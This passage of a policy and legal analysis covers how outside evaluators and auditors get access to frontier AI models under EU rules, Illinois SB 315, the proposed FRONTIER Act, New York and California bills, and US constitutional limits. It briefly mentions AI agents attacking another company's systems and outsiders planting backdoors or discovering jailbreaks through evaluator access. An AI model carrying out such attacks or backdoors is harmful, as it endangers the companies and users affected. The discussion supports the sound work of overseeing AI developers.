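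The Commission has been trying to build that capacity. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. In November the Commission chose a group led by the consulting firm Capgemini to develop tests of models' hacking abilities and carry out technical assessments on demand, according to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*. The other members are the consulting firm Wavestone and LNE, France's national testing laboratory. It's unclear whether their assessments will fall under Article 92. If they do, the Commission will have to consider any business the two consulting firms have with AI developers. Such business can be substantial for a large consultancy, as Accenture's partnership with Anthropic shows.

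The scientific panel is also new to its work. It first met in person on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Four days later, the AI Office invited proposals on embedded evaluation for a workshop in January 2027. The Commission listed questions about how long access should last, what evaluators may publish, and when a developer may redact or delay a report. The workshop concerns evaluators inside companies, but the answers could help the Commission fill gaps in its own regulation, which does not address duration or publication.

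### Proposals in the United States

The US government has considered reviewing models before release but still relies on agreements. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) describes a May 2026 New York Times report that the Trump administration was weighing an executive order. The order would have set up a working group of officials and industry executives to decide how the government could get early access to new models and vet them. One option was for the National Security Agency, the White House cyber director and the director of national intelligence to oversee the reviews. A bad review wouldn't necessarily have stopped a release.

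A review of this kind would have let the government see each model before the public did, which is earlier than Article 92 guarantees. Intelligence agencies also know a great deal about cyberattacks, so they would be well placed to recognise a model that could help with them. But an executive order mainly directs federal agencies. Without a statute, the government would probably have struggled to punish a company that withheld its model from review.

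Hatheway also argued that a review with no consequences isn't meaningful oversight, and that the companies under review shouldn't help design it. She thought intelligence agencies would concentrate on national security and neglect issues like privacy and the reliability of information. She preferred a network of independent research institutes, with their own computers and stable funding, that would test models before and after release and publish the results. Without a legal right of access to the models, those institutes would depend on the developers' permission, as METR does.

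The day after the Times report, CAISI announced expanded testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it already had with OpenAI and Anthropic. Like the White House Accord, the agreements are voluntary. The federal bills on pre-release evaluations in Tam's survey had not become law. No federal statute appears to let an American agency demand a frontier model for testing, so CAISI can test only the versions developers agree to provide.

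## Laws that require developers to hire auditors

Legislators can require each developer to hire a private auditor instead of having a government agency test models. Illinois enacted this requirement in July 2026 in the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create a nationwide requirement, and New York has its own bill. California has passed laws on who may audit AI systems, but they don't require any developer to hire an auditor.

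### Who owes what to whom

The developer owes the state a duty to hire an auditor. An auditor gets access only once a developer hires it, so an evaluator that no developer has hired cannot demand access, however well qualified it is. It also has no body to apply to for access, unlike a researcher under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act.

A hired auditor has some leverage that a voluntary evaluator lacks. If OpenAI withholds a record from Apollo Research, Apollo can say so publicly, but OpenAI has broken no law. If a developer withholds records that its statutory auditor needs, the auditor can decline to sign the report, and the developer then risks a penalty for lacking a proper audit.

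The auditor can't sue for access under the Illinois law, because only the state's Attorney General can bring a case, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). If the audit contract also promises access, the auditor could sue for breach of contract, but few auditors would sue a client they hope to keep.

### Compliance, adequacy and testing

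A law can have an auditor check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, the document describing how the developer identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. It can also have the auditor judge whether the framework is good enough, or test the model.

The three jobs can produce different verdicts on the same company. Suppose a developer's framework promises to test whether each new model can break into a company's network without help, and to hold back any model that succeeds in more than 10% of attempts. Its staff record 4 successes in 100 attempts and release the model. (These figures are invented.)

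- An auditor checking compliance reads the test records and the minutes of the release decision, and finds that the developer did what it promised.
- An auditor judging adequacy considers whether 10% is a sensible limit. It may well decide that it isn't, because at that rate an attacker who can try ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰).
- An auditor testing the model gets a helpful-only version, gives it better tools and records 15 successes in 100 attempts.

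All three auditors could be right. The developer kept its promise, the promise was too weak, and the developer's own test underestimated the model.

Auditors can check compliance from documents and interviews. To judge adequacy, they also need expert knowledge of the risk. Only testing requires access to the model, and the time and computing power to use it.

Illinois requires a compliance audit. The FRONTIER Act would add a judgement of adequacy for the largest developers. Neither they nor New York's bill expressly requires the auditor to test a model.

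A compliance audit would still fill a gap, since none of OpenAI's November agreements with outside evaluators covers whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. An audit can also lead to testing indirectly. Illinois requires a developer's framework to describe its approach to "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks". If a developer promises evaluators four weeks for biological tests and gives them four days, the auditor should report the difference. But a developer could promise to use outsiders only when it considers them helpful, which would leave the auditor little to check.

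### What Illinois requires, and what Congress and New York may add

Illinois was the third state to regulate large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to require a yearly independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but the requirements to have a framework and get an audit start a year later. The law sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or after.

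Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that assess AI developers. Large developers would need a yearly compliance audit, which any competent third party could perform. Very large developers would also have to retain an IVO to assess them continuously.

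The IVO would judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as reducing risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is hard to apply because someone who understands biological weapons may not know how to estimate a model's benefits. Under it, a very useful model could also pass while carrying more risk than a less useful one that fails.

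The bill would also stop states from imposing their own audit duties on frontier developers. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists the Illinois law among the statutes the clause targets, so the federal duty would probably replace the only state audit duty enacted so far.

The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), introduced in May, would add yearly checks by a "third party verifier" to the state's existing law on frontier AI. The New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), introduced in July, has the same text.

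| | Illinois SB 315 (enacted) | FRONTIER Act, compliance audit (proposed) | FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment (proposed) | New York bill (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Those that state law classes as large |
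| Auditor's job | Compliance with the framework and the law's other safety duties | Compliance with the framework | Adequacy of the framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards | Compliance with the framework; whether it is clear enough; whether redactions and public statements are justified |
| How often | Yearly from 2028 | Yearly, starting within a year of enactment | Continuous, with a report at least every six months | Yearly |
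| Who chooses | Developer | Developer | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Developer; from 2029, only accredited verifiers |
| Payment | Developer may pay, but not according to the result | Same | Regulations to set rules on funding and conflicts | Payment can't depend on the result |
| Publication | Developer publishes a summary and redacted report within 30 days | Same | Same, but officials can have redactions reviewed | Verifier publishes a summary within 60 days |
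| Highest penalty | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The Illinois law and the federal bill both apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but they would cover different companies. A research company that earns $100 million a year and has spent $2 billion on AI development would need a compliance audit under the FRONTIER Act, but not under the Illinois law. Such a company might use a powerful model internally and have almost nothing on sale, so a threshold that counts spending as well as revenue seems better suited to the risk.

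The rules on publication affect how much control the developer has over the findings. In Illinois, the auditor gives the report to the developer, which redacts it and sends the redacted version to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The developer must explain each redaction as far as it safely can, but the audit provisions give officials no right to the full report. New York's Attorney General could inspect the full report on request. Federal officials could do the same under the FRONTIER Act, which would also require an IVO to send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. This would make it harder for a developer to get a finding softened after seeing the final text, though the IVO might still show the developer drafts.

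### What the auditor may see

The next table quotes the wording on access in each law or bill. Here, a law "permits" access if it does not require the developer to hire an auditor.

| Law or bill | Status | Wording | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | "all materials reasonably necessary" | Facilitating, for documents |
| California SB 813 | Enacted | Nothing on access; no developer has "to engage an IVO" | Permitting |
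| California AB 1405 | Enacted | Auditors must report "material gaps in the evidence, information, systems, or access" | Permitting, with a duty to record what the auditor didn't get |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Proposed | "timely access to all materials, records, personnel, systems" | Facilitating, for documents, staff and systems |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | Proposed | "timely access upon request to unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems" | Facilitating, whenever the IVO asks |
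| New York S. 10373 and A. 11636 | Proposed | "any other materials reasonably necessary"; regulator to set "the level of access" | Facilitating, for documents, and possibly more by regulation |

Unlike the EU's Code of Practice, none of these provisions requires developers to tell outside evaluators that they can apply. The closest requirement is in Illinois, where developers must publish a report with each new model. The report must give the public a way to contact the developer, and large developers must also describe how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing the risks. It does not have to explain how evaluators can take part in future assessments.

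In Illinois, an auditor could argue that a model is one of the "materials" it needs, for example to check that a filter works as the framework describes. The list isn't limited to documents, but the same paragraph lets developers restrict "note taking, copying, retaining, or removing materials", which sounds like a rule about documents. The FRONTIER Act lists systems and staff separately from materials, which suggests that its drafters didn't think "materials" covered them. A developer would certainly point this out, though a different legislature's choice of words is only weak evidence.

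Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would have a better argument for getting the model. To get a licence, it must submit a plan of the benchmarks and methods it will use. If the Under Secretary approves a plan that includes testing helpful-only versions, the IVO can argue that it needs one to do its job, and the developer must grant timely access to whatever is reasonably necessary. In Hohfeld's terms, the IVO would hold a power, but it would still have to ask the U.S. Attorney General or a state attorney general to enforce the developer's duty.

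No American text in the table mentions computing power, connection speed or a minimum time for tests. Access to "personnel" should let an auditor question an engineer, but that isn't the same as having the engineer repair a broken connection. New York's regulator could fill such gaps, as the European Commission did when it added performance requirements to Article 92. The regulator would have until July 2028 to do so, but the yearly checks could begin much sooner.

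Security rules can also limit what an auditor learns. Illinois lets a developer require auditors to read materials on the developer's premises and forbid them to take notes or make copies. Without notes or copies, an auditor checking whether 5,000 test transcripts support the developer's summary couldn't run its own statistics or have a second expert check its reading. A ban that made the audit impossible would conflict with the duty to grant access, but the Illinois law doesn't expressly require the restrictions to be reasonable. The federal bill would give an IVO more protection. Any restrictions on the IVO would have to be reasonable and "narrowly tailored", and its report would have to describe any material limit on its access.

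Under Illinois law, giving a model to someone mainly for research or evaluation doesn't count as deploying it, so a developer can let outsiders test an early version without first publishing the report required for a release.

The penalties for refusing access vary widely. Illinois can fine a developer $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.005% of revenue for a developer that makes $20 billion a year. If the same developer shut out its IVO for 60 days under the FRONTIER Act, the penalty could reach $60 million, or 0.3% of revenue. The European Commission could fine it up to 3% of revenue for refusing access under Article 92. The FRONTIER Act would also let a court order the developer to comply, which may be more useful to an auditor than a fine because it could produce the missing records.

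### California's laws on auditors

California has come close to requiring audits several times. SB 1047, a bill from the 2023–24 session, would have required annual audits from January 2026, according to LegiPlex, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 he signed SB 53 instead. An earlier version of that bill required audits from 2030. Lawmakers removed the requirement to address opposition, according to the California State Assembly's committee analysis, *SB 53*.

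The two laws that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 regulate auditors rather than developers. SB 813, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, gives a state agency until January 2028 to write criteria for recognising IVOs. An IVO must have technical experts, manage its conflicts of interest, and be operated and managed independently of the company it assesses. It may charge that company market rates, but not rates that depend on the result. The agency must also decide how to suspend or end an IVO's recognition.

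SB 813 gives developers one reason to hire auditors voluntarily. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI system, the fact that an auditor examined the system under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer that expects lawsuits might pay for an audit to have this evidence. But it might decide that a report listing the system's weaknesses would help the plaintiff more.

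An earlier version of the law defined an audit to include assessing a model against an "advanced safety standard", according to the California State Assembly's *SB 813*. In the final text, an audit covers only the controls and systems a developer needs to comply with state law.

AB 1405 uses the same definition and creates a public register of auditors by January 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From then on, unregistered auditors can't offer or sell these audits. An organisation that only measures what a model can do, without checking compliance with a California law, probably won't need to register.

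Registered auditors can't assign staff to an audit if they worked on its subject for the developer in the previous 12 months, and nobody working on the audit may negotiate for a job with the developer during the audit. An earlier draft would also have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but that ban isn't in the final law. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's own independence rules instead.

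The duty to record gaps in access is probably the most useful rule for evaluators. If a developer let its auditor read reports about a model but not query the model, the auditor would have to say so in its own report. But the auditor gives that report to the developer, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it, so the public may never learn about the gap.

### The recommendations of November 2026

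In September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up both laws and asked four experts how to strengthen California's rules. They were Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, Rob Reich of Stanford University, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive. TheWrap reported that one idea under consideration was to make developers host an IVO inside their laboratories.

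Newsom released the non-binding recommendations on 18 November. Under them, the state would set baseline safety standards and require developers to undergo independent testing and verification "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment", according to Random Lengths News. This goes well beyond the Illinois law because outsiders would have to test models, starting before the models were finished. A tester who found dangerous behaviour during training could warn the developer in time to change the training.

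CalMatters also lists proposals under which California would license IVOs and could revoke the licences of those that lacked independence or technical skill. The state would also consider having its officials assign evaluations to auditors, so that developers no longer chose their own. The list doesn't include hosting an IVO on site.

If the state assigned evaluators to developers, a qualified group could get work even if every developer disliked its reports. No American law or bill now makes this possible. The state would have to know each group's expertise to avoid assigning a biology group to a cyberattack test. It would also have to stop evaluators from carrying one developer's secrets to another.

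The experts also suggested a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors, to fund a public computing cluster called CalCompute. CalMatters' account doesn't include the rate they proposed, but a 5% surcharge, for example, would raise $500,000 from a $10 million audit. Evaluators could use CalCompute to analyse test records or study open-weight models without relying on computing credits from a developer. But they couldn't run a closed model there unless the developer handed over the weights, which it would be very reluctant to do. A surcharge also makes thorough audits more expensive, so a tax on developers' revenue might be a better way to fund the cluster.

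From 7 December, legislators could introduce bills based on the recommendations. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work quickly on incident reporting and the power to shut down dangerous models, but the statement CalMatters quoted didn't mention audits. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and has since won a seat in Congress, has pledged to introduce AI safety legislation there. Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, welcomed the report for advancing the discussion of independent evaluation.

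### How much assurance an audit gives

Auditors can reach the same conclusion with very different degrees of confidence, so *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how far readers can rely on an auditor's conclusion.

| Level | How the auditor works | What it can conclude | Current status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | Mainly how a particular system behaves, provided the company's information is right | The best of current practice; recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
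| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements | How well the company as a whole manages its risks | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted across the company's systems, processes and risks | Similar conclusions, with greater confidence | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can check for deception by the company | That the company hasn't misled the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

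In the example of the network break-ins, an auditor at AAL-1 could report that the version it received succeeded in 15 of 100 attempts, but it would be assuming that the company had supplied the version it claimed to. At AAL-2, the auditor might compare the version with internal records and ask the staff who use it. The auditor would need AAL-4 to rule out that the company had swapped the model or altered the records.

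American laws don't use these levels, and their requirements don't match them neatly. An Illinois auditor examines the whole company, as AAL-2 requires, but may have to rely largely on documents the company supplies. The access in the FRONTIER Act could support an AAL-2 audit if the IVO used it fully. A statute could settle which level an audit must meet by naming one, but the legislature would have to define that level precisely enough for a court to apply.

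The paper also warns that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models. It recommends that auditors specify the conditions under which each finding holds. It also recommends periodic in-depth reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, alongside automatic monitoring and extra reviews after major releases or incidents. Illinois requires only the yearly audit. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would have to report within seven days of learning that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, and the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time.

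If the IVO decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development or use. Voluntary evaluators cannot start such a process.

### Are there enough auditors?

If a legislature requires audits before there are enough competent auditors, the audits may be bad. METR, for example, has a small staff that already works with several companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* supports audits but lists how to grow quickly without losing quality as one of the field's most urgent problems.

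The California Chamber of Commerce made a related objection to AB 1405. According to Citizen Portal, the Chamber's representative, Laura Bennett, called the bill "premature," saying that auditors had no objective standards to follow and that nobody could reliably judge their quality. She feared that a register would spread distrust. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, who testified for the bill, said that businesses couldn't function without audited accounts and that registered auditors could give the public similar confidence in AI systems.

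Supporters and critics of mandatory AI audits can both cite the comparison with accounting. Financial audits show that companies can open their records to outsiders without giving away their secrets. But accountants check figures against detailed rules that apply to every company, whereas each AI developer writes its own framework.

The Chamber's objection is strongest against audits that judge adequacy, because experts still disagree about which tests to run and how much risk to accept. It is weaker against audits that check compliance, because even without a mature science of AI risk, an auditor can find out whether a developer ran the tests it promised.

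Legislators have several ways to ease the shortage. Illinois allowed 18 months between the law's signing and the first audits, and few companies will need an audit. An Illinois auditor must have experience employing or contracting people who understand frontier model safety, so an accounting firm could bring in specialists. The FRONTIER Act would let an IVO subcontract specialised work while remaining responsible for all of it. A small biology group could then do one part of an assessment without having to audit a whole company.

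The FRONTIER Act would also delay the duty to retain an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one with capacity to take a client, so that no developer would break the law for lack of an auditor. But the duty would never begin if nobody qualified for a licence, which would give developers a reason to oppose licences. The bill would require Congress's audit office, the GAO, to report each year on how many IVOs exist and what keeps others from entering the field, so lawmakers would at least learn of a shortage.

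### Can auditors be independent of their clients?

An auditor that wants its contract renewed has a reason to be lenient. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. METR doesn't depend on audit fees for income, so a firm that does would presumably be under more pressure.

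Illinois bans making an auditor's pay depend on the audit's result and forbids the auditor and the developer to have a financial interest in each other. Neither rule stops a developer from replacing a strict auditor the following year. The Illinois law doesn't define "financial interest". Owning shares would surely count, but a consulting firm could argue that selling other services to the developer doesn't. California's AB 1405 is broader, since it covers any "financial, business, employment, or other interest or relationship" likely to impair independence. Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic might disqualify Accenture from auditing Anthropic under the California standard but not under the Illinois one.

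The FRONTIER Act goes further and requires an IVO to be independent of the AI industry, not only of its client. This may be hard to achieve because the bill's thresholds would leave only a handful of clients, all AI companies. An IVO with three clients could get nearly all its income from the industry.

The bill does give IVOs a reason to be strict. If a model that an IVO has verified turns out to lack acceptable safeguards, the IVO loses its licence unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. An IVO might protect itself by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make the important ones hard to find. Still, some defensive reporting seems less harmful than reports that leave problems out.

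Another part of the bill weakens this pressure. If a frontier model caused a catastrophe, victims couldn't sue the licensed IVO that had assessed it, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is reasonable, since few small organisations could get insurance against a billion-dollar claim, and the shortage of auditors would get worse if they had no protection. But the bill would also protect a careless IVO. *Frontier AI Auditing* favours targeted protection that depends on following good practice and leaves no gap in liability.

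Having the state assign auditors deals with the cause of the problem more directly. The developer might still pay the fee, but an auditor that upset it could get the next assignment anyway. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends several other safeguards, including standard contract terms, waiting periods for people moving between companies and auditors, and a supervisory body for auditors modelled on the one that oversees American accounting firms. These would also help, but the developer could still choose its auditor under all of them.

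### Could audits become box-ticking?

Compliance audits can reward vague promises. Suppose one developer promises outside testers 20 business days and another promises only "appropriate" testing. If both allow 15 days, the auditor has to report that the first developer broke its promise but may find nothing wrong at the second. Both companies would then have a reason to write less demanding frameworks the next year.

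New York's bill would reduce this problem by having the verifier report where a framework needs more detail. The FRONTIER Act would have the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks, and the California experts want the state to set baseline standards. If the common minimum were 20 days, both developers in the example would fail.

Audits against fixed standards can also become box-ticking if auditors keep checking for outdated risks. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends that auditors choose their own measures and change the scope of an audit when they find something unexpected. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would have to explain how its methods will keep up with new technology, and would lose its licence if those methods became obsolete.

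An Illinois auditor has less discretion, because it must report compliance if a developer has kept its promise, even a weak one. The law sets only the minimum contents of a report, so the auditor could add that the promise is too weak, but the developer could then hire a different auditor the following year.

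## Legal and security limits on compelled access

When a law requires a developer to give outsiders access to its model, the developer can object that the outsiders might leak the model, that the requirement takes its property, or that it violates constitutional limits on searches and compelled speech. If the law is a US state law, the developer can also hope that Congress will override it. Most of these objections apply much more to some kinds of access than to others, so a legislature can often meet them by changing how access is given.

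### What could leak

Hurel and colleagues held workshops with evaluators, AI companies and security specialists, and produced what they call indicative ratings of the risks of each kind of access. They rated ordinary queries high-risk only for the discovery of jailbreaks. Permission to read a model's internals carries a high risk of theft, because anyone who can read the weights may be able to copy them. Permission to change the internals is the riskiest overall, because an intruder could remove safeguards or plant a backdoor, and either change would affect everyone who later used that version.

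The theft of a model's weights is worse than most leaks because the developer can't take them back. A thief can run the model on their own machines, without filters, for as long as they like. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the complete model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

Hurel and colleagues' other examples mostly involve employees, contractors or customers. US prosecutors, for instance, charged a former Google employee with stealing information about the computers on which the company trains its models. There is little evidence that evaluators leak secrets, but few have had access to many secrets, so their record isn't very reassuring.

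Testing through an API is a poor way to steal weights. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, takes up two terabytes. An evaluator whose connection delivers 1,800 tokens a second receives about 7 kilobytes of text a second. Even if all of that text secretly encoded the weights, copying them would take almost nine years. A competitor would do better to train an imitation on the model's answers, which is called distillation. But paying customers can do that too, and OpenAI suspects the Chinese company DeepSeek of having done it. The public can't query the helpful-only version, however, and someone who stole an evaluator's password could use it for real attacks until the developer noticed.

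Evaluators could also learn smaller secrets about a model's architecture. Charnock and colleagues note that the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens can reveal, for example, the size of its internal layers.

### What the safeguards cost the evaluator

Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with methods other industries already use. Each method makes some part of an evaluator's work harder.

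**Testing on the developer's premises** keeps the weights and sensitive documents inside the building. The developer can provide a reading room, escort visitors and ban wireless connections on their devices. But evaluators depend on the developer's computers, may be unable to use their own software, and can't easily show a strange result to a colleague elsewhere. An escort who watches them work may learn what they suspect before they have finished checking it. For many tests, a restricted API provides the same protection with less burden, letting evaluators use some white-box tools while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

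**Separated duties** mean that no one can complete a sensitive task alone. One evaluator might write a retraining experiment, a second run it, and a third approve the results that leave the building, so a thief would need accomplices. This slows the work, and a team of three can hardly operate this way. It can also weaken the science, since the person who notices something odd in a transcript may not have permission to run the follow-up test.

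Hurel and colleagues want developers to vet evaluators' staff, and evaluators to pass a security assessment before they get access. If this takes six weeks and the developer announces a model four weeks before release, a new group can't be cleared in time to test the model before it is released. Small groups and foreign specialists would suffer most. Advance accreditation by a regulator would reduce the delay.

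Expiring credentials are easy to set up and keep accounts from staying open after the work ends, which is a common failure. Hurel and colleagues recommend automatic expiry. But Charnock and colleagues point out that independent replication needs stable access to the same model, even after newer ones have replaced it. An evaluator whose account closes on day 20 can't check on day 40 whether a reported fix works. The developer could issue a new, short-lived credential for the repeat test.

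**Privacy-preserving methods** are the most promising option but the least ready. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer where an evaluator's test can run on a developer's model without either side seeing the other's secrets. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove a statement, for example that a certain model produced a certain score, without revealing the model. Charnock and colleagues think such tools need to become more efficient on large computations, and note that enclaves still require all parties to be online at once. These methods also suit questions that the evaluator can specify in advance, but an evaluator who is still looking for the right question needs to read transcripts and try things.

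Hurel and colleagues designed their controls for access that a developer grants by agreement. When access is compulsory, a developer that never wanted evaluators can use security restrictions to make their work useless. It might insist, for example, that the only safe arrangement is one person in a room without a computer. A statute could let the developer propose safeguards but require it to show that evaluators can still run the same test under them. If it couldn't show this, a regulator would choose the safeguards. Evaluators should have to prove that they can protect what they receive.

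### Trade secrets in Europe and America

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code, except where EU trade-secrets law permits disclosure, such as to reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and they must protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it once it is no longer needed.

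The article limits what people may do with a secret after they receive it, but it doesn't let the developer withhold the secret from them. If the Commission orders access to a model's source code, trade secrecy is therefore a reason to handle the code carefully and to ask whether it is necessary, but not a sufficient reason to refuse access.

American developers can make a constitutional argument against compelled access. The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property. To register its pesticides, Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency its health and safety data. Congress had let the agency use some of these data to evaluate competitors' products and disclose some to the public.

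The outcome depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978, the statute guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so using or disclosing data submitted in those years in breach of that guarantee could be a taking. Congress changed the terms in 1978, and the Court held that a company that submitted data after that, knowing how the agency might use them, had no reasonable expectation of greater secrecy. Even where there was a taking, the company had to seek payment rather than stop the programme.

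Legislators can draw fairly clear drafting lessons from the case. A statute could let evaluators read a developer's training records and publish their conclusions, but not the records themselves, for models released a year or more after the law passes. Developers would then know the terms before releasing a model. The legislature should avoid promising complete secrecy and later allowing publication, which is roughly what happened with Monsanto's data from the 1970s. If evaluators keep the records secret, the developer also has little loss to claim for.

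Two later cases make this advice less secure. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a benefit that the government could grant in return for part of the crop. It distinguished *Monsanto*, which concerned pesticides, as a case about hazardous products. Developers would presumably argue that their models are more like raisins. Pesticides seem the better comparison for a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, but no court has decided this. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law under which the state could publish the ingredients of cigarette brands. Unlike publication, showing a secret to an evaluator who must keep it confidential does not destroy it.

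The nearest AI case also concerns publication. In December 2025 xAI sued California over AB 2013, a law that requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. According to Mondaq's *XAI Challenges California's Training Data Transparency Act*, the company argues that publication would take its trade secrets by destroying its ability to keep others from seeing them. In March 2026 federal district judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* reports that he found xAI had relied on generalisations and hypotheticals. The article also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published summaries without apparent difficulty. The ruling was preliminary and based on the weakness of xAI's evidence, so a developer that identified a specific secret and showed how a competitor would use it might do better.

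### Three constitutional arguments

Developers can make three further arguments under the US Constitution, each with a leading case. None of the cases involved an AI model or an outside evaluator, so the table contains predictions about how far each argument would reach.

| Argument | Remote testing | Evaluators on site | Compulsory publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical entry takes property: *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) | Little threat, unless free use of the developer's servers also counts as a taking | Serious threat | No threat |
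| Inspection needs a chance of prior review: *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) | Threat if penalties apply at once | Same | Little threat |
| The state can't compel certain speech: *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) | Little threat, except to an order to build a new version | Little threat | Serious threat |

#### Physical entry

California used to let union organisers enter farms to talk to workers, for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. In *Cedar Point*, the Supreme Court held that this was a physical taking of the growers' property, even though the organisers came only part of the time, because the growers had lost the right to keep them out.

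A law that placed evaluators in a developer's offices for months would be open to the same complaint. But the Court made exceptions, including one for access that the government requires as a condition of a benefit such as a licence, provided that the access is related to the purpose of the licence and roughly proportionate to the risk. The Court expected most health and safety inspections to pass this test, such as those of medicines and nuclear material. Evaluators who check for dangerous capabilities look more like those inspectors than like union organisers.

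Developers don't need a federal licence to release a model. A statute could create a registration system for frontier models and make access a condition of registration, though developers could cite *Horne* against that condition. The statute would be easier to defend if it let developers choose remote testing wherever that is sufficient, and limited visits to the areas and hours that a test needs. An auditor whom the developer has hired and invited in, as in Illinois, raises much less of a problem.

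Remote testers don't enter a developer's building, but the developer might still argue, again citing *Horne*, that free use of its servers takes its property, since that case involved goods rather than land. A legislature could remove this objection by paying for the use. If a hacking test uses 1.5 billion tokens and running the model costs $10 per million tokens (an invented price), the bill is $15,000. That is a small sum, although white-box work and engineers' time would cost more.

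#### Inspection without prior review

Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand. A hotelier who refused could go to jail for up to six months. In *Patel*, the Supreme Court held that the rule violated the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches, because hoteliers could not have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced a penalty. An administrative subpoena that the hotelier could challenge would have been enough, so the police didn't need a warrant each time.

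A law that let a regulator demand a developer's test logs by the end of the day and fine the developer for every hour of delay would have the same fault. It makes little difference whether the inspectors work remotely or on site. The FRONTIER Act's penalties of up to $1 million a day might cause a similar problem if they kept accumulating while a developer challenged a demand in good faith. The penalties would be legally safer if they paused during the challenge and resumed if the developer lost.

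Review takes time, which evaluators rarely have before a release. A statute could give the developer five days to object and a judge five days to decide, while testing went ahead on everything the developer didn't dispute. The developer would have to preserve the model and its logs in the meantime. If the law also postponed the release until testing ended, the developer would gain nothing by objecting just to delay testing. In an emergency, such as AI agents attacking another company's systems, courts generally allow the government to act before review.

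There is an exception for closely regulated industries, whose owners can expect inspections. The Court had recognised only four, including firearms dealing and mining, when it refused to add hotels. Frontier AI is not a strong candidate because the laws specific to it are too recent. The Fourth Amendment restrains private people only when they act for the government. An auditor chosen by the developer probably doesn't act for the government, but an evaluator assigned by the state, as California's experts have suggested, might.

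#### Compelled speech

California's AB 587 required large social media companies to report to the state on how they defined and moderated hate speech, disinformation and other controversial categories of content. X sued, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held in *X Corp. v. Bonta* that these provisions probably violated the First Amendment. The court applied strict scrutiny, which few laws survive, because the provisions made companies express opinions on contested political questions. California later settled and gave up enforcing them.

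Laws that make a developer publish judgements could be challenged on the same grounds. If a statute required a company to declare whether its model's benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, the company could argue that the state was forcing it to take a position. Laws that require only confidential reports may also be open to challenge. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same court blocked a requirement that online companies assess how their services might harm children and give the state their assessments on request.

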